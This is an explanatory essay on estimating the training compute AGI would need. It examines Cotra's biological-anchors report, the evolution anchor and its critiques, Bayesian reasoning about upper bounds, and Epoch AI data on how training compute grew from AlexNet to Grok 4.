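# Does the growth of deep learning count against very large training-compute requirements for AGI?

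## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Many forecasts of when it will arrive start from computation. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit the data. The arithmetic this takes can be counted, so a forecaster can ask how much it would take to train an AGI, and then when somebody will be able to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as using a concrete measure, compute, as a proxy for a date.

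People disagree about how much training compute AGI would need, and most of the evidence they argue over comes from the 2010s. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, which is a factor of about a million per decade. GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI and the largest training run of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Some estimates of what AGI needs are near 10^40, roughly thirty million billion times as many. A sceptic can argue that the requirement must be enormous, because a millionfold increase failed to produce AGI. An optimist can reply that AI improved so much over the same decade that the requirement must be far below 10^40.

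The best-known estimates in this range come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used quantities from biology to estimate how much computation training might need. The largest of these quantities is the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, but judges that its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

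### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic on two numbers that may have a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. FLOP/s measures speed in FLOP per second. Cotra's central guess for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three. GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore roughly midway between 10^23 and 10^24 on a logarithmic scale, and about 16.5 orders of magnitude below 10^40.

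Training compute is the total FLOP that goes into making one system. Running the system afterwards takes additional compute, but far less for any single use. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. To process one token (a word or a piece of one), it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) approximates training compute as the number of parameters, times the number of data points, times a small number of FLOP. For GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens of training text and about six FLOP per parameter per token, this gives the 3 × 10^23 above. Training GPT-3 thus took about as much arithmetic as running it on nearly a trillion tokens. Published figures usually omit some training compute. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, count only the final training run because papers often do not report the trial runs before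 it.

Confusing the compute needed to run AGI with the compute needed to train it can move a forecast by decades. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra described an older tradition, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, that expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Those forecasts put AGI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they underestimated how much compute it would take to find the right program to run on such a computer, a search that machine learning does through training.

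### The target and the requirement

Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the interview, she gave it an economic test, which is that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. A system could pass that test without being AGI. For example, one that was excellent at most scientific and office work but hopeless at negotiation might well speed up growth tenfold. Cotra expects gaps of this kind and puts a transformative model somewhat below a human in overall ability, so her figures may be a little low as estimates for AGI. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI the biological anchors method in a nutshell* uses a narrower target, AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

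The training requirement is the least training compute that would produce AGI with the algorithms of a stated year. If a run of 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would have produced AGI, and no smaller run would have, then the 2020 requirement is 10^30 FLOP, whether or not anybody could have afforded it. The definition includes a year because better algorithms can get the same result with less compute. Cotra estimates the requirement for 2020, assuming that researchers have roughly two to five years to work out the design and that the necessary data and training environments exist.

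Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters give a probability distribution over it, called the requirement distribution. A simple one might put 30% below 10^30 FLOP, 40% between 10^30 and 10^35, 20% between 10^35 and 10^40 and 10% above that, which implies a 70% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. Cotra told Filan that hers spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A distribution should also allow for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough, or that compute is the wrong thing to measure. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue Habryka published in 2023, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gave only even odds that a compute-based model would turn out to have captured most of what mattered.

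The horizontal axis of such a distribution is nearly always the logarithm of the requirement, so every order of magnitude has the same width. This makes the distribution easier to read, since an ordinary axis running up to 10^40 would squeeze everything below 10^38 into its first hundredth. A better reason is that estimates of the requirement are products, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Cotra's formula for a neural network multiplies the computation the model does per second of experience, the seconds of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and the number of such episodes in training. Her range for the feedback delay alone runs from one second to a billion seconds, and uncertainty that wide is naturally measured in factors of ten.

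The choice of a linear or logarithmic scale affects the probabilities too. If someone spreads belief evenly over all values from zero to 10^40 FLOP, 90% of it lands above 10^39, and the chance that 10^35 would suffice is one in a hundred thousand. This amounts to near-certainty that the requirement is gigantic, even though an even spread looks modest. An even spread over the logarithm from 10^24 to 10^40 (a log-uniform prior) gives each of the sixteen orders of magnitude about 6%. This is also an assumption, and the results depend a good deal on the endpoints, but it does not settle the question in advance.

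### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule prescribes how evidence should change a probability. For two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, and an observation E, its most convenient form uses odds:

odds of H1 to H2 after seeing E = odds before × [P(E if H1 is true) ÷ P(E if H2 is true)]

The ratio in square brackets is the Bayes factor. It measures how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

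In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra compared the hypothesis that AI gets more and more interesting as computation increases with the hypothesis that it stays dull however much computation people use, because they lack deep insights that computation cannot supply. She suggested that someone who had started at 50/50 should, after looking at the world, shift "pretty hard" towards the first. She gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. If recent progress had an 80% chance of happening if more computation helps and a 10% chance if it does not, the Bayes factor is 8, and even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A doubter who had started with odds of 1 to 4 for the first hypothesis would end at 2 to 1 in its favour.

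Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a Bayes factor of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking it is. A Bayes factor also compares only the hypotheses used to calculate it. The Bayes factor of 8 in the example favours "computation helps" over "computation does not help", but it leaves open whether AGI needs 10^28 or 10^40 FLOP, since computation helps in either case. Cotra herself made the related point that the idea that scaling works covers both agents built from language models and a brute-force simulation of evolution.

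The same procedure works for a whole distribution, with each order of magnitude treated as a hypothesis. We multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to total 100%. For example, if four ranges have 25% each and an observation rules out the lowest, the other three rise to 33% each, and their odds relative to one another stay the same.

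### Three claims about 10^40

People who cite a figure near 10^40 FLOP may mean that it is the most likely requirement, or only that it deserves some probability in the tail of the distribution. They may also mean it as an upper bound, an amount that would be enough even if much less might do.

Cotra does not make the "most likely" claim. She gives about 10% weight to her evolution hypothesis, which has a median near 10^41 FLOP, while the hypothesis she considers most likely has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. She makes the tail claim, since she gives roughly another 10% to a requirement larger than the evolution hypothesis predicts. She thinks one could defend 25% for this, but does not see how one would defend 50%. She also makes the upper-bound claim in a probabilistic form, giving about 90% probability that the compute predicted by the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough.

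*Fermi estimate of future training runs* reasons in the same way about model size. It argues that between 2 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^16 parameters should be enough to match the brain on any task that takes a person a second or less. It assumes that the brain uses its full capacity on every such task, which it calls conservative and highly unlikely, so many abilities should need much smaller models. Quoting the upper figure as a forecast of what AGI will need would misread the argument, which is about how many parameters would be enough.

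Evidence can count against one of these claims while leaving the others unaffected or even strengthening them. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks 10^40 is the most likely requirement, then observes something that is four times as probable if the requirement is much lower.

| Requirement | Probability before | Chance of the observation | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
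| Well below 10^40 | 40% | 80% | 0.32 | 73% |
| Near 10^40 | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 23% |
| Well above 10^40 | 10% | 20% | 0.02 | 5% |

A requirement near 10^40 is no longer the most likely, but it still has a probability of 23%, which is too high to ignore in planning. The probability that a run of about that size would be enough has risen from 90% to about 95%. An argument against 10^40 as a best guess may therefore support it as an upper bound.

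### Three facts in the scaling record

The sceptic and the optimist at the start each combined facts that need separate treatment: training compute grew, no training run of the 2010s produced AGI, and AI systems became more capable.

The growth of compute reflects changes in chips and budgets, and it most directly supports inferences about when training runs will reach a given size. If runs kept doubling every six months from GPT-3's level, they would reach 10^30 FLOP in about eleven years and 10^40 in about twenty-seven. Whether that pace could last is a separate question. Using this calculation to predict when AGI will arrive also requires a separate estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

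Training runs had used up to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP without producing AGI, which is evidence that this much compute was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra therefore reduces the probability at the low end of her distribution, in what she calls a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. The probability she removes moves to higher values, and how much of it reaches 10^40 FLOP depends on the shape of the rest of the distribution before the update.

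Improved abilities also bear on the requirement because they can be compared with what each hypothesis would have led one to expect at a given level of compute. Cotra notes that AI systems made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution spent on them. She takes this as a reason to think that evolution's total would be enough, which supports the upper-bound claim. Getting from improved abilities to an actual figure for AGI also requires a judgment about how close those abilities are to AGI, and people disagree widely about that. Cotra told Filan that she had heard some people argue that AGI was a thousand years off, because only a small share of jobs had been automated, and others argue that it was a couple of years away, because AI had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language and these only had to be combined.

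## Where estimates near 10^40 FLOP come from

Two of the six estimates in Cotra's 2020 report are near 10^40 FLOP. She released the report as a draft, and in her covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the quantitative estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share key graphics on social media. The report still became a standard reference. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from a 2023 mentorship programme, cite a survey of what people defer to on AI timelines, in which only respondents' own inside views ranked ahead of Cotra's report.

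### The six anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate of the training requirement that starts from a quantity in biology. All of Cotra's anchors depend, directly or indirectly, on how much computation a brain does, and for this she relies on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the total is around 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. The hidden computing that many people believe neurons do would therefore dominate the total only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much as a synapse.

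For three of the anchors, Cotra imagines a neural network somewhat bigger than a brain. A transformative model need not match people at everything, which might save a factor of ten. Against that, human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's. Her example is the camera, which has fewer megapixels than an eye and costs more to make. The net result is a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then extrapolates from existing networks how much data it would need. The three versions differ in horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback (typically half a minute, nine hours or a year). With a year's horizon, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, and roughly one data point per parameter, the arithmetic is:

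10^16 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 3 × 10^14 data points ≈ 10^38 FLOP

Fairly ordinary assumptions about machine learning therefore lead to a figure within two orders of magnitude of 10^40 FLOP, even without estimating the computation done by evolution.

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the running speed and the long horizon but reduces the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Her reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes, a far smaller space than that of all possible brains. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in about 32 years by 1,000, partly because existing systems need much more experience than people do. For example, GPT-3's training text came to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems during the evolution that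 led to humans.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to about 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
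| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | No biological quantity | No estimate | 10% |

The medians all refer to 2020 algorithms. Cotra removes amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which raises the lifetime median to about 10^28 FLOP. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude because the anchors lie far apart and each has a wide spread. The overall median is near 10^35 FLOP. Added up from the top of the table, the weights reach 35% with the genome anchor and 65% with the medium-horizon network, so the overall median should fall near the medium-horizon estimate.

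The same weights from Cotra's distribution imply a probability of about 30% that the requirement exceeds 10^38 FLOP. Half of the long-horizon weight lies above 10^38, its median, which contributes 7.5 percentage points. At least half of the evolution weight does too, which adds 5 points, and the 10% for a requirement beyond every anchor brings the total to at least 22.5%. Most of the remaining evolution weight also belongs above 10^38, since its median is three orders of magnitude higher, and the upper tail of the medium-horizon estimate adds a few more points.

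Cotra told Filan that assigning the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that most of the criticism she had received was about them. Some critics thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought nothing less than the evolution anchor would be. She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because they would need a sharp break with how machine learning works. As a check, she tried equal weights, which left the median much the same. Equal weights barely change the upper end either. With 15% for each anchor and 10% for none of them, the minimum probability that the requirement exceeds 10^38 FLOP rises from 22.5% to 25%.

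### Adding up evolution

The evolution anchor is the product of three numbers: how long nervous systems have existed, how many animals had one at any moment, and how much computation each performed per second.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

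For the number of animals she looks to nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she takes 10^21. One well-studied species has an estimated 7,500 synapses, so she gives each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP every second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, come to 7 × 10^24, which is almost as much. But humans were far rarer for most of their history, while tiny animals have probably always been about this numerous, so Cotra treats the worm as the average ancestor. The result is:

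10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The inputs are rough. The range for the worm population alone allows estimates from 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP, and Cotra writes that she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others.

Cotra's figure is 10^41, but people also cite 10^43 and 10^45. Her formula gives 10^43 if one uses the top of the nematode range and assumes ten times as much computation per worm. The 10^45 figure comes from Ege Erdil, whose method counts energy instead of neurons. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, Erdil starts with the Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin. The Earth's energy budget would therefore allow about 10^47 erasures a year.

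Erdil then lowers the figure by two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, four or five because real systems fall well short of the limit, two or three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin. That leaves around 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. This is how much information processing the planet's energy could have supported, which must be more than its nervous systems did.

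Ahuja and Schmidt think most of that energy went into processes much less efficient than even Erdil's deductions allow. They get 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, and 2 × 10^40 using the rate for a whole human body. They prefer the second as an upper bound. The closeness to Cotra's 10^41 is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their method and Cotra's both need an estimate of how many FLOP nervous tissue performs. A mistake in that estimate would shift both answers together.

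### A soft upper bound

Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution anchor as a "soft upper bound". The reasoning is that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so researchers with the same amount of computation could at worst imitate that process and would probably find a better one. The bound is soft because these premises might be false, and Cotra allows for that by assigning a 10% probability to a requirement beyond all the anchors.

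Even under the evolution hypothesis, she thinks less than 10^41 FLOP might be enough. She multiplies that figure by a distribution with a median of 1 (no change) and a long tail towards smaller values, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The hypothesis therefore includes some probability that the requirement is well below 10^38 FLOP.

Evidence that AGI needs less than 10^41 FLOP counts against that figure as a best guess but supports it as an upper bound. A critic of the upper bound has to explain why 10^41 FLOP might fail to produce human-level intelligence a second time, when people use it instead of evolution. Perhaps Cotra's count leaves out part of what evolution used, or evolution was lucky, or human methods are worse than natural selection in some way that computation cannot fix. Nobody can test this directly, since 10^41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude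 more than anyone could reasonably afford when Cotra wrote.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's sum covers only the computation done by animals' neurons. Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. He compares this to training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which requires a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network. He accepts, however, that as much computation as evolution used would very probably produce something as intelligent as a human.

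The size of the correction depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Sempere suggests the video game *Minecraft*, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as a simple example, and a planet with a realistic atmosphere as a demanding one. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for such simulations for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric model. Both are too small compared with 10^41 to change the anchor.

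That reply is less decisive than its figures make it look, because they cover a single game world or weather model, while rerunning evolution requires a habitat for 10^21 animals. Cotra's figures allow 10,000 FLOP/s for each animal's nervous system. If simulating an animal's body and immediate surroundings takes another 10,000 FLOP/s, the total doubles. If it takes a million times as much, the anchor rises by six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. The smaller amount might be enough for a worm that lives by a few chemical gradients, but probably not for a world with realistic fluids, plants and predators.

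The highest estimate comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct it, he estimates the compute needed to simulate every atom at one FLOP per second by multiplying four numbers: 10^10 people, 10^28 atoms per person, a factor of 10^6 for all other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds. The result is 10^60 FLOP, 19 orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that the factor of a million seems arbitrary and that, arguably, not every atom in every human mattered to the development of intelligence. They add that one FLOP per second per atom is almost certainly far too low, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

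Cotra had considered the problem. A comment under the forum version of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* quotes her as finding it "less clear" for this anchor that running the model would take more compute than simulating its environment, though she still thought this likely. According to Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere consulted, an extra 10% of compute would be within the estimate's precision, an extra 100% would be a concern, ten times the original would be a mistake, and 10^10 times would be a disaster. Sempere does not claim to know how large the extra amount is. He recommends only a small shift towards later dates, of between 0.1% and 10% for most readers.

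Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up after about fifteen hours. They also came to doubt the exercise. The anchor is appealing because it is based on what evolution actually used, and assuming a simpler world with a smaller population would replace that with a guess about what might have been enough.

### Whether evolution was lucky

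The bound could also fail if evolution succeeded against the odds. Intelligent observers can only exist on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would see that it had evolved on theirs whether this was common or extremely rare. The route to humans may have included several "hard steps", each very unlikely within the time that the Earth stays habitable. If so, most reruns of evolution with 10^41 FLOP would end without anything like a human.

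Erdil tried to estimate the size of this correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's median scenario, a civilisation that expands through space arises on one planet in 10^20, after about six hard steps. If the only way to account for that rarity were to rerun evolution on 10^20 simulated planets, the anchor would rise by twenty orders of magnitude. But Erdil also uses an observation by the AI researcher John Schulman that one computation running N times longer is much more useful than N separate ones of the original length.

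In the standard model of hard steps, the chance of completing six of them in sequence grows with roughly the sixth power of the time available, as long as success remains unlikely. A run about 2,000 times as long would therefore make up for odds of one in 10^20, while increasing the compute required by only a little over three orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concludes the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at 10^47 FLOP at most.

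Erdil also gives an argument for making no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps are on average evenly spaced, which would put the most recent one about 300 million years ago. He thinks the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated from those of gorillas. If so, developing them was not a hard step, and a rerun of evolution would not need unusual luck to produce them.

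This argument depends on which hard steps count as relevant. Cotra's sum begins 600 million years ago, so a hard step 300 million years ago falls inside the period that a rerun has to repeat. If that step produced something that intelligence needs, such as a flexible vertebrate brain, part of the correction applies again, unless engineers could simply supply it.

### Savings from a directed search

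Natural selection also wasted much computation, and avoiding that waste would lower the anchor. Cotra gives two examples. The size of an animal population depends on the food and space in its habitat, not on how many individuals an efficient search for intelligence would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since clever animals often die by accident. A designer could use smaller populations and less noisy tests. For instance, if 10^15 worms at a time would have worked as well as 10^21, the anchor would fall from 10^41 to 10^35 FLOP.

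Existing systems suggest that savings on this scale are possible. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra estimates that animal nervous systems together performed more than that every second. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, we would expect AlphaStar to be only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

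Cotra still leaves the median at 10^41, which she admits is partly a "fudge". She leaves out the savings to make up for places where she may have undercounted, for example by ignoring whatever came before true neurons, or the computation needed to simulate the DNA of animals with hardly any neurons. She also notes that a reduction of several orders of magnitude would put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon network at 10^38. That would be odd, because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to represent the view that modern training methods are less efficient than they seem. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt review, would instead cut the anchor's weight to 3%, because evolutionary search is so inefficient.

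Jennifer Lin, another of those critics, gives a reason to expect smaller savings. Evolution produced a much wider range of brain designs than researchers had explored by 2020, including designs with complicated feedback and brains that rewire themselves during life. If intelligence needs a design from outside the range that researchers know, they would have to spend compute searching that wider range. Lin does not quantify this.

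### Whether biology bears on machines at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the approach regardless of the numbers used. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) presents his case as an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for around 2010 based on the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec could have had the biology right and still been wrong, because nobody knew that a given amount of computation would produce a given result. He makes the same complaint about Cotra, arguing that engineered systems use computation differently from brains and that the first AGI may not even have the properties her formula multiplies together.

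Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives an analogy for this in his review *Biological Anchors*. A Victorian scientist might have tried to predict spaceships by extrapolating the growth of ocean-going ships, using the size of the moon as an anchor. He would have had a measurable trend and a plausible target, but he would have missed the invention of the rocket.

Yudkowsky's objection can't be expressed in orders of magnitude, because he wants to discard the anchors rather than adjust them. He expects new methods to bring AGI considerably sooner than Cotra forecasts. If he is right, her estimates are too high to be good forecasts, but they would still hold as upper bounds.

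In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that Cotra never assumed AGI would come from present-day deep learning. In his view, her report describes one expensive way to build it. Once somebody can afford that, they can use it or anything cheaper, so discovering a better way only brings the date forward. Karnofsky had already made the case at more length in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still finds the biological anchors method useful.

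The remaining disagreement is about whether the compute-heavy route would work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky thought that something not too far from that architecture was a strong contender. Later events have favoured Karnofsky's view. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up where people challenged them at the time. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about one specific architecture and training method, and developers have since changed both. Later progress is therefore good evidence that scaling did not stall early, but much weaker evidence about what happens at 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP.

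This objection applies less to the evolution anchor than to the neural-network anchors, because the evolution anchor does not depend on GPT or any other particular design. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls dismissing an older evolution-based estimate as absurdly large, and says its main attraction was that it "didn't require having any idea whatsoever of what you were doing". This is a fair criticism of a forecast, because researchers do have some idea of what they are doing. But not needing that knowledge is an advantage in an upper bound, because a method that requires fewer insights has fewer ways to fail.

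An upper bound this high is also compatible with requirements as different as 10^27 and 10^40 FLOP. Karnofsky accepts that the anchors offer no argument against expecting AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He recommends the method mainly to people who feel that AGI is nowhere near and can safely be ignored.

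## How training compute grew, and why growth is not a requirement

Unlike the estimates near 10^40 FLOP, which come from biology, figures for the compute developers have actually used come from counting the arithmetic in individual training runs. One early count is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis usually cited as *AI and Compute*. It compares AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, and finds a 300,000-fold increase in training compute. The compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

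OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilization rate, typically 33%. For AlexNet, the first method gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second gives 5 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure growth of several orders of magnitude.

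### Where the count starts and ends

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a much larger dataset. These are some of its best-known entries, together with the largest run it lists for 2010:

| System | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (language) | Johns Hopkins University | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 |
| AlexNet (images) | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
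| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | DeepMind | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| AlphaStar (*StarCraft*) | DeepMind | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (language) | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (language and images) | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (language, images and speech) | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

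Training compute is usually said to have grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in the 2010s, but the figure depends on which runs one compares. From the largest run of 2010, the increase is 6.3 orders of magnitude to AlphaStar and 6.8 to GPT-3. The increase to GPT-3 is only 5.8 if one starts from AlexNet, but 8.9 if one starts from the dataset's first entry, a small image network of May 2010 that took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP.

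AlphaGo Zero is a bigger problem, because a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 200 times the figure in Epoch AI's table. The two figures may differ because only one counts the games that the program played against itself. Most of its compute went into simulating games to generate data, which is one reason Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out when measuring the trend among the largest systems. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and concluded that growth had stalled. Using Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much.

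A trend line through many systems is less sensitive to a single entry. Sevilla and colleagues fitted such a trend and found that training compute doubled every six months, compared with about every 21 months before 2010. They also identified a group of very large systems, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled every ten months, but they were not confident that the group was distinct. Epoch AI's summary gives growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, and its regression on 428 models gives 4.7x. At 4.4x a year, compute grows by 6.4 orders of magnitude in a decade.

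### Growth since GPT-3

Training compute for the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Larger runs may exist that nobody outside the companies can estimate. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable new base models released in 2023.

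A company's newest model also does not always use the most training compute. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

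The explanation involves the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen tasks, such as solving problems step by step. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with two equally good models that each cost $2 million to post-train, one of which costs $200 million to pre-train and the other $20 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage under competitive pressure.

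These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not cutting back. Epoch AI expected final runs to start growing again, because post-training was growing fast enough that it would soon make up a large share of their compute. Even so, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest run in the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the best available model used.

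### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A comparison between AlexNet and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, shows where the growth came from. AlexNet's training used two graphics cards for five or six days, and each could do about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Llama's used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, at up to 10^15 FLOP/s each. That is 8,000 times as many chips, each about 630 times as fast, for 13 times as long:

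8,000 × 630 × 13 ≈ 6.6 × 10^7

The two models' compute figures differ by a factor of 8 × 10^7, so these three causes explain nearly all of the growth. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the growth came from using more chips.

Repeating this growth would be hard. Another 8,000-fold increase in chips would take 128 million H100s. At the end of 2025, the AI chips operating worldwide were equivalent to about 12 million H100s, under one of Epoch AI's assumptions about how long installation takes. A training run 13 times as long as Llama's would last more than two and a half years.

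Epoch AI has made the same split for the growth in the largest models' training compute from 2018 onward. The number of chips grew by 1.69x a year, the length of training runs by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 40%, 33% and 27% of the growth.

Run length will probably be the first of these to stop growing. A developer who trains for too long ends up with a worse model than if they had started later with newer methods and chips. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027. If the other two causes then continued at their recent rates, growth in training compute would fall from about 4.2x a year to between 2.4x and 2.7x. Developers could offset this by buying chips faster.

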